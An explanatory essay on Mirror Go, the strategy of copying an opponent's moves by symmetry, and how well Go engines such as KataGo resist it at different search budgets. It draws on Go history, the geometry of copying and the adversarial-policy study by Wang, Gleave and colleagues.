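# Mirror Go against Go-playing AI, and what search does to it

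## Go, Go engines and the meaning of a search budget

Mirror Go is a strategy in which one player answers each of the opponent's moves with its symmetric copy, classically by rotating the move 180 degrees about the centre of the board. Copying takes almost no skill, but Go engines are known to be weak against it. These programs pair a neural network with a look-ahead search and have outplayed the best human professionals since the late 2010s, yet they have lost games to opponents who did little except copy them.

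How much of the weakness remains depends on the engine's search budget, which is how far it looks ahead before each move. The evidence is thin. The only controlled test, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), found little of the weakness left once the engine KataGo examined four positions per move, a tiny amount of search. The copying program in that test reflected moves across a corner-to-corner line instead of rotating them about the centre, and it copied mechanically, with no judgement about when to stop. The test therefore does not cover a human who mirrors in the classical way and breaks off at a well-chosen moment.

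### The parts of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first. A stone stays where it was placed unless the opponent captures it. The empty points next to a stone along the grid lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines, not diagonally, form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes it from the board.

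Groups stay safe by making eyes, which are empty points that the group encloses. If a surrounded group has only one eye, the opponent can capture it by filling its outside liberties and then playing in the eye. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, because an enemy stone played in either eye would have no liberties and the group would still have the other eye.

When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players are in a capturing race, or semeai. Each side fills the other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually survives. If the counts are equal, whoever moves first usually wins.

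A ladder is a chase in which the defender extends a group that is down to its last liberty, gaining a second, and the attacker immediately takes one away. This repeats along a diagonal, often for dozens of moves. If the chase runs into the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, the group dies. If it runs into one of the defender's stones, the group escapes and the attacker is usually in serious trouble. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the outcome. Engines are oddly bad at ladders, and according to Wang and colleagues, they misjudge them even when they search thousands of positions per move.

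The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, a player's score is the number of points that the player's stones occupy plus the empty points that only those stones surround. Human players agree at the end on which stones have no hope of survival and remove them before counting. Computers need something stricter. In Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*, an interview with an AI researcher who rebuilt the engine AlphaGo as a sabbatical project, Jang explains that engines train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave nothing to agreement, so that a program can score any final position. In practice a stone that everyone would call dead still counts for its owner until somebody captures it. (Wang and colleagues used a slightly softened version that clears away stones inside territory the opponent holds beyond any dispute.)

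Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives a fixed bonus called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws. If the players together claim all 361 points, Black needs 185 of them to win with a komi of 7.5, and 184 with a komi of 6.5. Reverse komi gives the bonus to Black instead. Komi matters a lot in Mirror Go because a player who copies tends to finish with nearly the same area as the opponent.

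The centre point, which Go players call tengen, is the only point that a 180-degree rotation leaves in place, so a stone there has no mirror image. The other 360 points form 180 pairs. Because the total is odd, the two players can never divide the whole board equally.

### How an engine learns and picks a move

The usual design for a strong engine comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4-1 in 2016, and from its successor AlphaZero. The core of this design is a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs. One output head, called the policy network, gives a probability for each possible next move. The other, called the value network, estimates who will win from the position.

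The network learns by self-play. It starts from random weights and plays games against itself, with a tree search before each move. The search usually finds a better move than the policy's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the policy to reproduce the result of the search, and adjusts the value estimate to predict who won the game. A better network improves the searches, which improves the training data, and the cycle repeats. By Wang and colleagues' count, the strongest KataGo network of 2022 went through about 57 million games of this.

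An engine that learns by self-play hardly ever faces an opponent who copies it for a hundred moves, and Wang and colleagues note that Mirror Go is typically not part of an engine's training. When KataGo plays without search, it accounts for board symmetry by averaging the network's outputs over rotated and reflected copies of the position, which steadies the policy. This makes the policy treat equivalent positions alike, but it doesn't help KataGo detect that an opponent is copying.

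Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the two outputs to choose a move. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, adding one new position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring move at every fork. A move's score is the average value estimate found so far below it plus a bonus, which is large for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as the search revisits them. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the estimate updates the average of every position along the path. Once the budget runs out, the engine generally plays the move the search visited most often.

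The policy therefore guides the search early on, and the value estimates gradually gain more influence. A move with almost no policy probability can go unexamined for a long time, even if it is the right one. If the value network misjudges a whole type of position, the search averages many wrong estimates.

### Why the evidence is mostly about KataGo

David Wu created KataGo, described it in a 2019 paper and remains its lead developer. Jang told Dwarkesh that the project cut the computing power needed to train a very strong engine from scratch 40-fold, and that most Go players now train against KataGo. It is open source, so anyone can run it at home, and volunteers donate computing power to its continuing training. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, the Go teacher Nate Morse gave another reason for its popularity: KataGo estimates the score in points,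 which is how humans judge a game, whereas earlier engines showed only the probability of winning.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available engine and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. KataGo's whole training history is also public, which let them compare versions. In their paper, Latest is the strongest network from their 2022 experiments, and cp127 is a network from about a quarter of the way through training.

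KataGo may well be harder to exploit than the typical engine, because Wu has repaired several known flaws by hand and not every engine has such repairs. For instance, he feeds ladder outcomes and liberty counts into the network as extra inputs. If KataGo is harder to exploit, results from it alone would understate the problem in other engines.

### Visits and playing strength

Search budget is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the search examines per move. Visits are more convenient than seconds because they do not depend on the hardware. With one visit, or "no search", the engine evaluates only the current position and plays directly from its policy network. With four visits, it examines the current position and about three continuations.

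Wang and colleagues estimated Latest's strength at different search budgets in Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. The top human was rated 3,845 at the time.

| Visits per move | Estimated strength of Latest |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | About 2,738 Elo, a weak professional |
| 8 | About 3,063 Elo, within the world's top 500 |
| 128 | Superhuman from roughly here upward |
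| 512 | About 4,500 Elo, over 600 points above the top human |
| 10 million | Far beyond any human; over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware |

Four visits, then, is well inside the human range. Most people who use an engine seriously give it far more.

The other figures depend on the no-search estimate, which comes from a fairly long chain of inference. It starts with ELF OpenGo, an engine that won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 while using 80,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues assumed that this version would beat the best human at least 90 percent of the time, which puts it at 4,245 or more, and they added 150 points for a later, stronger version. An early KataGo network was about as strong as that later version. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the early network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. They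 extrapolated that the early network would gain another 834 points going from 1,600 visits to 80,000. Subtracting both gaps from 4,395 gives 2,738.

Each link adds error. The chain also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin, and exploits are exactly the cases where this breaks down. For ordinary play the figure seems reasonable, though. Bots that ran a slightly weaker network without search on KGS, an online Go server, ranked alongside top-100 European players. (Elsewhere in the same paper Wang and colleagues call the bare network competitive with top professionals, which is more generous than their own calculation supports.)

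Rating rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of visits, so each doubling of the search budget adds a similar number of points. The extrapolated gain of 834 points from a fifty-fold increase in visits works out to about 150 points per doubling.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2-1 in a three-game match in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap, in which Black places two stones before White's first move and White's komi drops to half a point. Morse told Lantz that this handicap is worth about 18 points. Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin explained the choice before the match by saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

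Korea JoongAng Daily reported that KataGo could weigh 26,000 variations within the 20-second limit in that match. If a variation means a visit, this is about 200 times the budget at which Wang and colleagues put the superhuman threshold, and about 1/400 of their largest setting, 10 million visits. Morse also thought that the organisers had toned down some of KataGo's features for handicap play, so the result may slightly overstate the human side's strength. Shin told reporters that consistent wins at this handicap were far from certain.

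### What counts as an exploit

An engine can lose to a better engine, or to itself with a bigger search budget, without having any particular flaw exploited. Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity. They define an exploit as a strategy that beats a strong engine but loses to players that engine beats. The engine under attack, which they call the victim, stays fixed while the attacker looks for weaknesses, and the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

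Their best-known attack program fits the definition. It defeats KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into forming a ring-shaped group and then capturing the group. It plays poorly against people. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on KGS it ranked around 17 kyu, on a scale that runs from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu and then through the expert dan grades. Shin's wins do not fit the definition, since Shin is stronger than any other human and started about 18 points ahead. Morse told Lantz that the wins involved no adversarial tricks of this kind.

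There were decent theoretical reasons to expect few such cases in Go. Idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real training falls short of that, and self-play may never settle in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the options beat each other in a circle. But Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, which would make such circles rare among strong engines. The ring attack is a fairly direct counterexample, and it means that there may be an easy way to beat even a highly rated engine.

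Copying is about as simple as a strategy can be, so a copier's win against a professional-strength engine looks like the same kind of circle, where the copier beats the engine, the engine beats competent humans, and competent humans beat the copier. Whether it is one depends on how easily a competent human can punish a copier, and on why the engine sometimes fails to.

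## Why copying the opponent can win, and how it is refuted

A player who copies every move to the end loses to anyone who knows one of a few tricks. The strategy is much harder to punish when the player chooses when to stop copying, and a few top professionals relied on it for years. The difference depends mostly on how much tengen, the center point, is worth and who gets it.

### Two ways to copy

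Each point has coordinates (column, row), with columns counted from the left edge and rows from the bottom. Tengen is (10,10), and the classical copy of (x,y) is (20−x, 20−y). A stone at (4,3), near the lower left corner, is copied at (16,17), near the upper right.

Either player can copy. If Black copies, Black opens at tengen (10,10), the one point without a copy, and then answers each White move with its rotation. If White copies, White does so from the first move, for example answering (16,4) with (4,16). Tengen then stays empty, and Black can take it at any time. When Black does, White has no copy to play and must choose its own move.

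The best-known game of the first kind dates from June 1929, when Go Seigen, later the greatest player of his age, first met Kitani Minoru. Go opened at tengen and copied Kitani until move 65, according to Rapley (2025) in *Shinfuseki*, a history of the opening experiments the two men later led. Other accounts say he stopped a move or two earlier. Kitani won, and Go is said to have copied out of nervousness. Rapley notes that most Go circles disapprove of the strategy. Japanese players call it Taiko Go, after a possibly apocryphal story that the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi used it against the founder of the Honinbo house, the leading family of professionals.

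The most persistent copier as White was Fujisawa Kuranosuke, who later took the name Hosai. *1001 GoGoD games for your Coffee Break #8* (TMark, 2013) recounts that the strategy worked for him against many of Japan's strongest players, including Go Seigen in 1957. When Go's pupil Rin Kaiho asked for advice before an important game against Fujisawa, Go showed him the lost game. Rin then copied Fujisawa, for the longest run known in professional play, and won. Sakata Eio also turned the strategy back on Fujisawa in a 1975 Meijin league game, which *Go Paradoxes* (Grant, 1984) reprints. Black can do this by playing at tengen, because White then has to move next and Black can copy from there.

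In the forum thread *mirror go* (mhlepore, 2014), the Go historian John Fairbairn wrote that one professional refused to play Fujisawa and that others called for a ban on copying. He credits the change in opinions to komi and, probably more importantly, a counter-strategy by Yamabe Toshio, who beat Fujisawa so badly twice in a row that Fujisawa gave up copying. In Korea, Seo Bong-su copied Cho Hun-hyeon repeatedly, sometimes with the same sequences.

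The thread began with a 2014 league game in which Lee Sedol, as White, copied Black's moves until Black took tengen at move 23. A Dutch 4-dan in the thread doubted that "copying" was a fair description. Lee had told an interviewer that he did not play Mirror Go because it is difficult to win that way, and that he would use it if it were any good.

### What a symmetric board is worth

Suppose the game ends with every point claimed, Black on tengen and the rest of the board perfectly symmetric. Each of the 180 pairs then gives one point to Black and one to White, so Black has 181 points and White has 180. If White receives a komi of k points,

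Black's margin = 181 − 180 − k = 1 − k.

The formula depends only on the final position, so it doesn't matter who was copying.

| Komi | Black's margin on a symmetric board | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to White | −6.5 | White |
| 6.5 to White | −5.5 | White |
| 0.5 to White | +0.5 | Black |
| None | +1 | Black |
| 7.5 to Black (reverse komi) | +8.5 | Black |

At normal komi, then, Black loses a symmetric game and has to gain points by breaking the symmetry. With a komi of 7.5, Black needs only four more points than in a symmetric game, and with 6.5 only three.

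If Black is the copier, White can play quietly, let both sides settle, and win on komi. Black's copying is a threat only when komi is below one point. Herman Hiddema, the same Dutch 4-dan, gave this answer to a beginner in *Countering mirror go?* (2010), and added that without komi, or with reverse komi, White has to work against a copying Black as Black normally does against a copying White. In the thread *Mirror Go as white*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, calls Black's copying under reverse komi one of the harder cases.

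The analysis so far assumes area scoring. Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones but not the stones on the board. A Black stone on tengen is then worth nothing in itself, and Black's margin on a symmetric board is −k. Without komi that is a draw, so even in 1929 Go Seigen couldn't have won by copying to the end unless his stone on tengen gained him points. Grant retells an old tale of a Japanese ambassador who, as White, copied a team of Chinese players and drew every game. Grant is sceptical, since any of the Chinese players could have broken the symmetry by taking tengen.

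When White copies under normal komi, White wants tengen to be worth less than komi when Black finally takes it, and Black wants it to be worth more. In *A mirror tale*, a player describes copying as White on a 9-by-9 board. Black used White's shortage of liberties to cut in the centre and took tengen at move 17. By the player's count, this put Black ahead by five points of territory and one captured stone. White judged that six points could not beat a komi of 6.5 and played out the endgame. Black won by 4.5 points because the server had set komi to 0.5 to allow for the difference in rating. Black's five-point lead on the board would have lost under a komi of 6.5.

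### Does copying cost White anything?

If copying were simply bad play, Black wouldn't need a refutation and could get ahead just by playing well. In the forum discussion *What about mirror go?*, jlt argued roughly that White's best move is by definition at least as good as the copy, so a White player as strong as Black should look for the best move instead.

The argument is right but doesn't show how many points copying loses. Another participant, jann, asked why copying a perfect Black player should lose even one point by move 20 or 30. If it loses nothing, White keeps the whole komi as a lead until the centre starts to matter. jlt conceded that nobody knows how much copying loses, and that a White player with a much weaker opening than Black's should copy for a while. A weak human who copies an engine plays moves that a very strong player chose on the other side of the board.

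In the post that opened *What about mirror go?*, Spight suggested that copying may even favour White, because it uses up the large moves in pairs and leaves the komi intact. In one line he followed from an opening tool based on AlphaGo, White copied seven times in a row and seemed to lose nothing. ELF OpenGo's commentaries, however, generally favour Black in copied positions after move 4. Spight also warned that engines rarely examine copying moves, so they may all misjudge them. He could settle the matter on a 3-by-3 board, where White does worse by copying an opening move on the side.

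Copying also saves time. Uberdude, a British 4-dan in the same thread, pointed out that Black has to spend a lot of time planning how to make tengen valuable, while White can play fast and think during Black's turns. This matters less against an engine with a fixed number of visits per move.

Copying quickly becomes a worse strategy once the two halves of the board need different answers. Matthews's introductory column *Mirror Go* (2000) gives an example in which Black takes tengen at move 9 and copies sensibly up to move 15. White then plays a stone inside Black's large framework. Copying that move would be nearly irrelevant, because Black urgently needs to attack the new stone and keep it from connecting to safety. The tengen stone can still be valuable, but only as part of that attack.

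### Why symmetry guarantees nothing in Go

Copying the opponent is a winning strategy in some games. In Piet Hein's TacTix, players take turns removing adjacent counters from a single row or column of a square grid. In the version where whoever takes the last counter wins, the first player on an odd-sized grid can win by removing the centre counter and then answering each move with its reflection through the centre. A move on one side cannot spoil the matching move on the other, so the copier always has a reply and takes the last counter.

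This fails in Go for two reasons. First, an extra stone can hurt its owner by filling a liberty of its own group. Matthews contrasts this with Hex, where owning a point is never a disadvantage. Second, captures remove stones, so a move on one side of the board can change whether the copied move works.

A symmetry argument proves that White has no guaranteed win in Go without komi. Players may pass, so if White had one, Black could pass on the first move and use White's winning strategy. The proof doesn't help the copier, because it shows that a good strategy for Black exists without identifying it, and it fails once White receives komi.

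Captures far from the centre are harmless to the copier. If Black captures five stones in the lower left, White captures the matching five in the upper right, and neither side gains. Copying fails when the captured group touches its copy, because removing the group gives the copy new liberties and the mirrored move no longer captures it.

A small group can touch its own copy only around tengen. If a group contains the point p and a stone of its copy is next to p, then by 180-degree symmetry the group also contains a point next to the copy of p, on the far side of the centre. The group must therefore stretch from one side of the centre to the other, which is a long way across the board unless p is near tengen.

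### A worked capture at the centre

Take an empty board with White copying, and let Black play right in the middle. The moves are Black (11,10), White (9,10), Black (11,11), White (9,9), Black (10,11), White (10,9), Black (9,11), White (11,9). The result is a 3-by-3 block with a hole at tengen:

```
row 12    .  .  .  .  .
row 11    .  B  B  B  .
row 10    .  W  +  B  .
row  9    .  W  W  W  .
row  8    .  .  .  .  .
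column    8  9 10 11 12
```

Each side has one connected group of four stones. Black's group has six outside liberties: (8,11), (9,12), (10,12), (11,12), (12,11) and (12,10). White's six are these points rotated 180 degrees around tengen: (12,9), (11,8), (10,8), (9,8), (8,9) and (8,10). Tengen is a liberty of both groups, so each has seven liberties, and it is Black's turn.

Black now fills White's outside liberties in the order just listed, from (12,9) to (8,10). White copies each move, filling Black's from (8,11) to (12,10). After move 20, each group's only liberty is tengen, and it is Black's turn. Black plays there and captures all four White stones. White cannot copy that move, and the Black group is safe for the moment because the capture gives it new liberties.

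Every move in the sequence is legal. Each is played on an empty point, and no group runs out of liberties before move 21. Move 21 fills the last liberty of both groups, but the rules allow it because the capture happens first and restores Black's liberties. No ko arises (a position in which the players could retake a single stone forever, which the rules prevent).

White loses this race if both sides only fill liberties, because they have equal numbers of liberties and Black moves first. White can escape by extending into the open board around the block instead of copying, and the earlier the better.

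Black wins by taking tengen at move 21 but loses by taking it at move 9. At move 9, the stone fills a liberty of both groups, leaving each with six, and it is then White's turn. White wins the race by filling Black's liberties and captures five stones at move 20.

The other version of Mirror Go, in which Black opens at tengen and copies White's moves, fails for the same reason. If the colours in the diagram are exchanged and a Black stone is added on tengen, White has the upper group of four, Black has the lower four plus the centre stone, and each side has six liberties with White to move. White fills Black's liberties, Black copies, and at move 20 White captures five stones, including the one on tengen. The centre stone doesn't add a liberty to Black's group because the points around it are all taken.

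This is the most useful trick against a copying Black when komi is below one point, because White then cannot rely on komi. Grant gives a similar refutation and says it let the Japanese abandon an old rule that started every game with two stones of each colour on the board. That rule had kept Black from opening at tengen and copying throughout.

### The other ways to break the copy

A head-on ladder is the standard trap for a White player who copies. Black sets up a ladder that drives a White group towards the centre, and the copied moves build a second ladder that drives a Black group towards the centre from the opposite side. Black reduces the White group to one liberty, White does the same to the Black group, Black extends, White extends, and so on along the same diagonal. When the ladders meet, Black is a move ahead. Black can then capture the running White group by playing on tengen,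 a move White cannot copy because the point has no mirror image.

In Matthews's example White has to stop copying early, perhaps at move 14. Grant mentions a professional game of Fujisawa's in which two ladders approached each other from opposite sides of the board. This trick doesn't work against a Black copier, because the tengen stone already stands in the ladders' path, as one player complained in the thread *Opponent mirrors your moves*.

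In a symmetric position, if White's groups on the two sides can only connect through tengen, the centre point, then so can Black's. Whoever plays there connects their own groups and separates the opponent's with one move, and Black can choose when to do it. Schachus, a player posting in the same thread as jlt, says that copying works as long as the battles are local, but White has to be careful once Black can make a move that helps in both fights. A KataGo user in the thread *Mirror Go as white* reports that the engine tends to win this way, with an enormous capturing race that tengen decides.

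If Black is the copier, White can win quietly by making the tengen stone worthless. Once White has settled groups on every side of the centre, that stone surrounds and threatens nothing, and Black is left with only the single point in the formula above. Normal komi is larger than that, so White wins.

Black can also win without a capture by making the last large play on the board. If the other big moves come in matched pairs, each player gets one of every pair, and Black also gets tengen, which has no pair. If Black has kept enough open space in the middle, tengen may be worth more than komi. Spight advised keeping large moves available so that breaking the symmetry brings a large gain.

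All of these counters need preparation, and White can stop copying while Black prepares. A Black move that only makes sense as a trap is wasted if White doesn't fall for it, and according to Uberdude an early tengen is often worth less than komi. Twitchy Go, a player of about 4 kyu who sometimes copies as White, describes checking at each move whether to keep copying, and spending more time thinking when copying than when being copied. Hiddema similarly says White should copy until Black makes a bad move and then deviate, so Black has to set up a counter without making a bad move, which isn't easy.

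So a competent human can punish a mechanical copier fairly reliably, but a copier who knows when to stop copying is a serious opponent. If a copier beats an engine without ever deviating, the engine has missed a refutation that a prepared amateur could find. The win is partly ordinary Go skill if the copier broke off at a good moment and played well afterwards.

### Copying across a diagonal

Diagonal mirroring uses a reflection instead of a rotation. Across the line from the lower left corner to the upper right, the copy of (x,y) is (y,x). The 19 points on that line, from (1,1) to (19,19), have no copy, compared with one point under rotation. The other 342 points form 171 pairs.

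The rest of this comparison is deduced from the geometry, not observed in games. Suppose the board ends symmetric away from the line and Black holds n of the 19 line points. Black's margin after a komi of k is n − (19 − n) − k, or 2n − 19 − k. If the players share the line as evenly as possible, with ten points for Black, the margin is 1 − k, as before. Black needs 14 of the 19 points to win with a komi of 7.5, and 13 with a komi of 6.5. So the scoring alone gives neither side a new advantage.

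Contact between stones changes much more. Under rotation, a stone shares a liberty with its own copy only if it is directly beside tengen, and only two pairs of points are. Under reflection, the stones at (a,a+1) and (a+1,a) share two liberties, (a,a) and (a+1,a+1), both on the line of reflection. There are 18 such pairs, running from corner to corner. Almost anywhere along the line, the opponent can therefore start a fight that the copier cannot mirror, without first steering the game into the middle.

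In the lower left corner, Black plays (3,4), an ordinary opening move, and White copies it at (4,3). Black then plays (4,4) and (3,3), which have no copies because they lie on the line of reflection. If White replies elsewhere both times, White's stone at (4,3) has two liberties left, (5,3) and (4,2). Black plays (5,3), White copies at (3,5), and Black captures the stone by playing (4,2). White cannot capture Black's stone at (3,4) the same way, because it is connected to the stones at (3,3) and (4,4).

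Breaking the copy this way also does little to weaken the player's position. An early move at tengen tends to put Black at some disadvantage, which is a large part of why classical copying is hard to refute. But (4,4), (3,3), (16,16) and (17,17) all lie on the line of reflection and are standard opening moves, so a player who has never heard of Mirror Go will probably play one of them in the first few moves. A program that copies by reflection cannot copy such a move and has to follow some other rule.

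Diagonal mirroring should therefore be considerably easier to beat than the classical form, at least for a player who recognizes it. A network playing without search may not recognize it, and the cramped corner fights that reflection produces could lead the network into mistakes that aren't predictable from the geometry.

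## The controlled test of mirroring at different search budgets

A network playing without search mostly copes with diagonal mirroring. Wang and colleagues found this in a study mainly about attack programs that they had trained against KataGo. To see whether a short hand-written rule could do the same job, they wrote a few, including Mirror Go, and played them against the same victims.

The mirror program occasionally beat victims that played without search, and none of the hand-written programs did well against the undefended engine at four or more visits. In this test, the weakness that search removed was probably mostly the engine's habit of passing too early, rather than a vulnerability to copying. Once the researchers blocked early passing, the mirror program hardly ever won even against an engine without search, so search had very little left to fix.

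### Four programs that know almost no Go

The appendix on these baseline attacks describes four programs. Edge plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room, working inward from the edge. Spiral also works inward, but in a fixed counterclockwise order. Random plays any legal move. Edge and Spiral imitate what the trained attackers seemed to be doing. Wang and colleagues included Mirror Go because they considered it a classic novice strategy.

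AlignmentResearch's *Go Attack*, the code repository for the project, has the same mirror rule as the paper. (It also has a fifth program, which passes on every turn.) The rule has three steps:

- If the opponent's last move (x,y) is off the line from the lower left corner to the upper right, play its reflection, (y,x).
- If the move is on that line, reflect it across the other diagonal instead, so that (a,a) becomes (20−a, 20−a).
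- If a stone already stands on the target point, play the closest legal point, counting distance in steps along the grid lines.

The second step makes the program's play closer to classical copying than a plain reflection would. It pairs up the points on the line of reflection, so tengen is again the only point without a partner. On the other 36 points of the two diagonals, the program replies exactly as a classical copier would. These include the four corner star points, so an engine that opens at (16,16) and then (16,4) gets the replies (4,4) and (4,16).

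On the remaining 324 points the two forms differ. The program copies moves in the upper left corner into the lower right corner and vice versa, which still keeps the fights far apart. But it copies most moves in the lower left and upper right corners into the same corner. It answers a stone at (3,4) with one at (4,3), diagonally next to it, whereas a classical copier would answer at (17,16).

The corner capture that beats copying by reflection also works against this program. When Black adds (4,4) and (3,3) to attack the stone at (4,3), the program answers at the far end of the diagonal, with (16,16) and (17,17). Black captures the stone, though White meanwhile takes most of the opposite corner. Black can do this without knowing anything about Mirror Go, since surrounding a weak stone in the corner is ordinary play.

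The third step is the weakest part of the rule. Tengen stays in place under both reflections, so when the victim plays there, the program has to pick one of the four neighbouring points. If it picks (10,9) and the victim later plays (9,10), the mirror image is already filled, so the program must use the fallback again. One break in the symmetry therefore tends to cause more. The program chooses each fallback move by distance alone, so the move may fill one of its own liberties or eyes.

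AlignmentResearch does not specify how the program opens as Black or how it responds when the victim passes. The opening matters because a classical Black copier starts at tengen, where its stone is useful, and a program that starts anywhere else isn't playing the strong form of the strategy.

### The victims and the rules

The four victims were Latest, cp127, and a version of each with the pass-alive defence. The trained attacks had exposed a serious flaw in undefended KataGo. It would pass while enemy stones it treated as dead were still in its territory, the attacker would pass too, and the game would end with those stones counting against KataGo.

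After the search finishes, the defence sets the victim's probability of passing to zero unless the victim has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. Territory is pass-alive if it would survive even if its owner passed forever and the opponent kept playing there. The defence also forbids the victim to play inside its own pass-alive territory, because otherwise KataGo might run out of other moves and fill in its own eyes.

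The defence works against early passing. A trained attack that had beaten Latest more than 99 percent of the time lost all 1,600 of its games against Latest-def. The drawback is that games get longer. In the first preprint, from 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that the average game against the trained attack grew from 95 moves to 421, which is possible on a 361-point board because captures free up points.

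Komi was 6.5 throughout. The games used modified Tromp-Taylor rules, which clear enemy stones only from pass-alive territory. KataGo's settings matched these rules, and the researchers turned off the options that make it pass more readily against humans. These rules were also the most common in its training data, and training drew komi at random from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1. Unfamiliar rules are therefore not a good explanation for the losses.

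Wang and colleagues varied the victim's visits and plotted each program's win rate and average margin. They describe the results mostly in words and do not state how many games each pairing played, which matters for rare wins. If a program won none of 100 games, for example, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true win rate would still extend to 3.6 percent. The difference between a program that "never" wins and one that wins "very occasionally" could therefore be only a few games.

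### Against the undefended engine, copying was not the best simple attack

Edge, which places random stones around the rim of the board, did best. Playing White, it won 45 percent of its games against Latest without search, a network that plays ordinary Go at the level of a weak professional.

The baseline programs' results depended heavily on colour. In the first preprint, Wang and colleagues wrote that the programs won only through komi and so never won as Black. The final version says that the wins are "usually" due to komi and that the programs "almost never" win as Black, so there were presumably a few exceptions. If Edge had played half its games with each colour, its overall win rate would have been about 23 percent.

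Early passing probably explains why komi decides so many of these games. Suppose Latest is Black and passes while the attacker's stones are scattered through every open area. An empty region that touches both colours scores for neither side, so each side scores only its stones on the board. If there have been no captures, Black and White have the same number of stones, and White wins by the komi of 6.5. White can lose six stones and still win by half a point, as long as the emptied points stay neutral.

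Now swap the colours. The attacker is Black and has one more stone than Latest when Latest passes, so the count is one point in the attacker's favour, minus 6.5. The attacker loses by 5.5. Hence the same blunder by Latest loses the game when it is Black and costs it nothing when it is White. (The trained attack did better than this because it also claimed a corner of its own, and it could win with either colour.)

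Any program that keeps placing legal stones and avoids losing too many of them can win this way as White, whether or not it copies its opponent. The mirror program meets that description, so its wins against undefended Latest could come from symmetry or from the same weakness that lets Edge win.

From four visits up, none of the programs worked well against Latest. Search can catch a premature pass by examining its own pass followed by the opponent's pass in reply. The game is over on that branch, so the search uses the actual result instead of the value network's estimate. The network may estimate a near-certain win, but the final count shows a loss. In principle this takes only a few visits, though the number depends on the probability the policy network gives to the opponent's pass.

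The sharp drop at four visits is good evidence that a little search helps against crude programs like these. It is much weaker evidence about copying, because an engine that merely stopped passing early would probably show the same drop.

### What was left once the victim could not pass early

The defended victims give a cleaner test. Against Latest-def without search, the mirror program won very occasionally. cp127-def lost to the mirror program but to none of the others. Edge, the best of the four against undefended Latest, never beat cp127-def.

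This ordering makes sense because Edge, Spiral and Random play bad moves, and a victim that has to finish the game will eventually capture most of their stones. The mirror program copies the victim's moves, many of which are also good on the other side of the board. If Black never breaks the symmetry, White wins on komi, and a network without search might occasionally fail to break it.

These wins can't come from premature passing, since the defence rules it out. The two other possible artefacts also look unlikely to explain them.

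The defence can lose games by forcing the victim to play in a seki, where two groups share their last liberties and whichever player fills one of them lets the other capture. Both players should leave a seki alone, but a defended victim isn't allowed to pass while it has a legal move outside its pass-alive territory, so if the only such moves are in the seki, it has to play one. Wang and colleagues show a position of this kind, in which undefended Latest with 128 visits correctly passes. Copying by reflection could well produce sekis, because a stone next to the line of reflection shares two liberties with its copy, both on the line. But a program that copies mechanically is unlikely to profit from them. When the victim plays on one of the shared points, the program replies at the far end of the line, and the victim can then capture first. To capture first itself, the program would need its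 fallback rule to pick the right point by luck.

Scoring is the other possible artefact. In a Reddit thread about the first preprint, co-lead author Adam Gleave explained that KataGo scored all the games except those against the hand-written programs, which the baseline script scored. If the script had failed to remove dead stones from the victim's pass-alive territory, it would have given the attackers points they hadn't earned. But then Edge, Spiral and Random should have benefited too, since they leave plenty of dead stones and a defended victim is not allowed to play inside its pass-alive territory to capture them. None of the three beat cp127-def, so a large scoring error seems unlikely, at least in the final results.

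The rare wins fit the explanation that Wang and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, drawing on discussions with David Wu. A game of Go is long, so even an engine with no counter-strategy has many chances to play a good move that also breaks the symmetry. Copying therefore doesn't win consistently, but it can win the occasional game in which no such move comes up. The test supports this explanation for the reflecting program. Whether it also holds for a classical copier depends on how often ordinary good moves break a rotation. They should do so less often than they break a reflection, since a rotation brings stones into contact with their copies only around tengen.

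It is unclear whether Wu meant rotation or reflection. The paper describes the copier as mirroring moves "across the board diagonally". A classical mirror player copies a move in one corner to the diagonally opposite corner, so the phrase fits rotation at least as well as reflection. If Wu meant rotation, the experiment tests an easier opponent than the one he described.

### How far the result carries

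The result is weak evidence about human copiers, who can choose when to stop copying and can think when a move has no copy. It is something like a lower bound on the danger, which could be a lot higher with a competent classical copier.

The test also doesn't cover low komi or reverse komi, where copying as Black is most dangerous. At 6.5 komi, a Black copier loses even a perfectly symmetric game, so the copying programs' poor record as Black is almost no evidence of whether the engine can handle a Black copier.

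The exact threshold of four visits depends on the match settings. After the first preprint, Wang and colleagues reran the trained early-passing attack with settings closer to normal match play. The attack had originally won 80 percent of its games against Latest at 32 visits, but with the new settings the same attack won only 15.3 percent at 8 visits. The researchers had also tried to play the attack's strategy by hand, and succeeded only when KataGo ran with an option that makes it more willing to pass. Since settings can change one program's results this much, "four visits" is best taken as a rough sign that these weak programs can withstand hardly any search.

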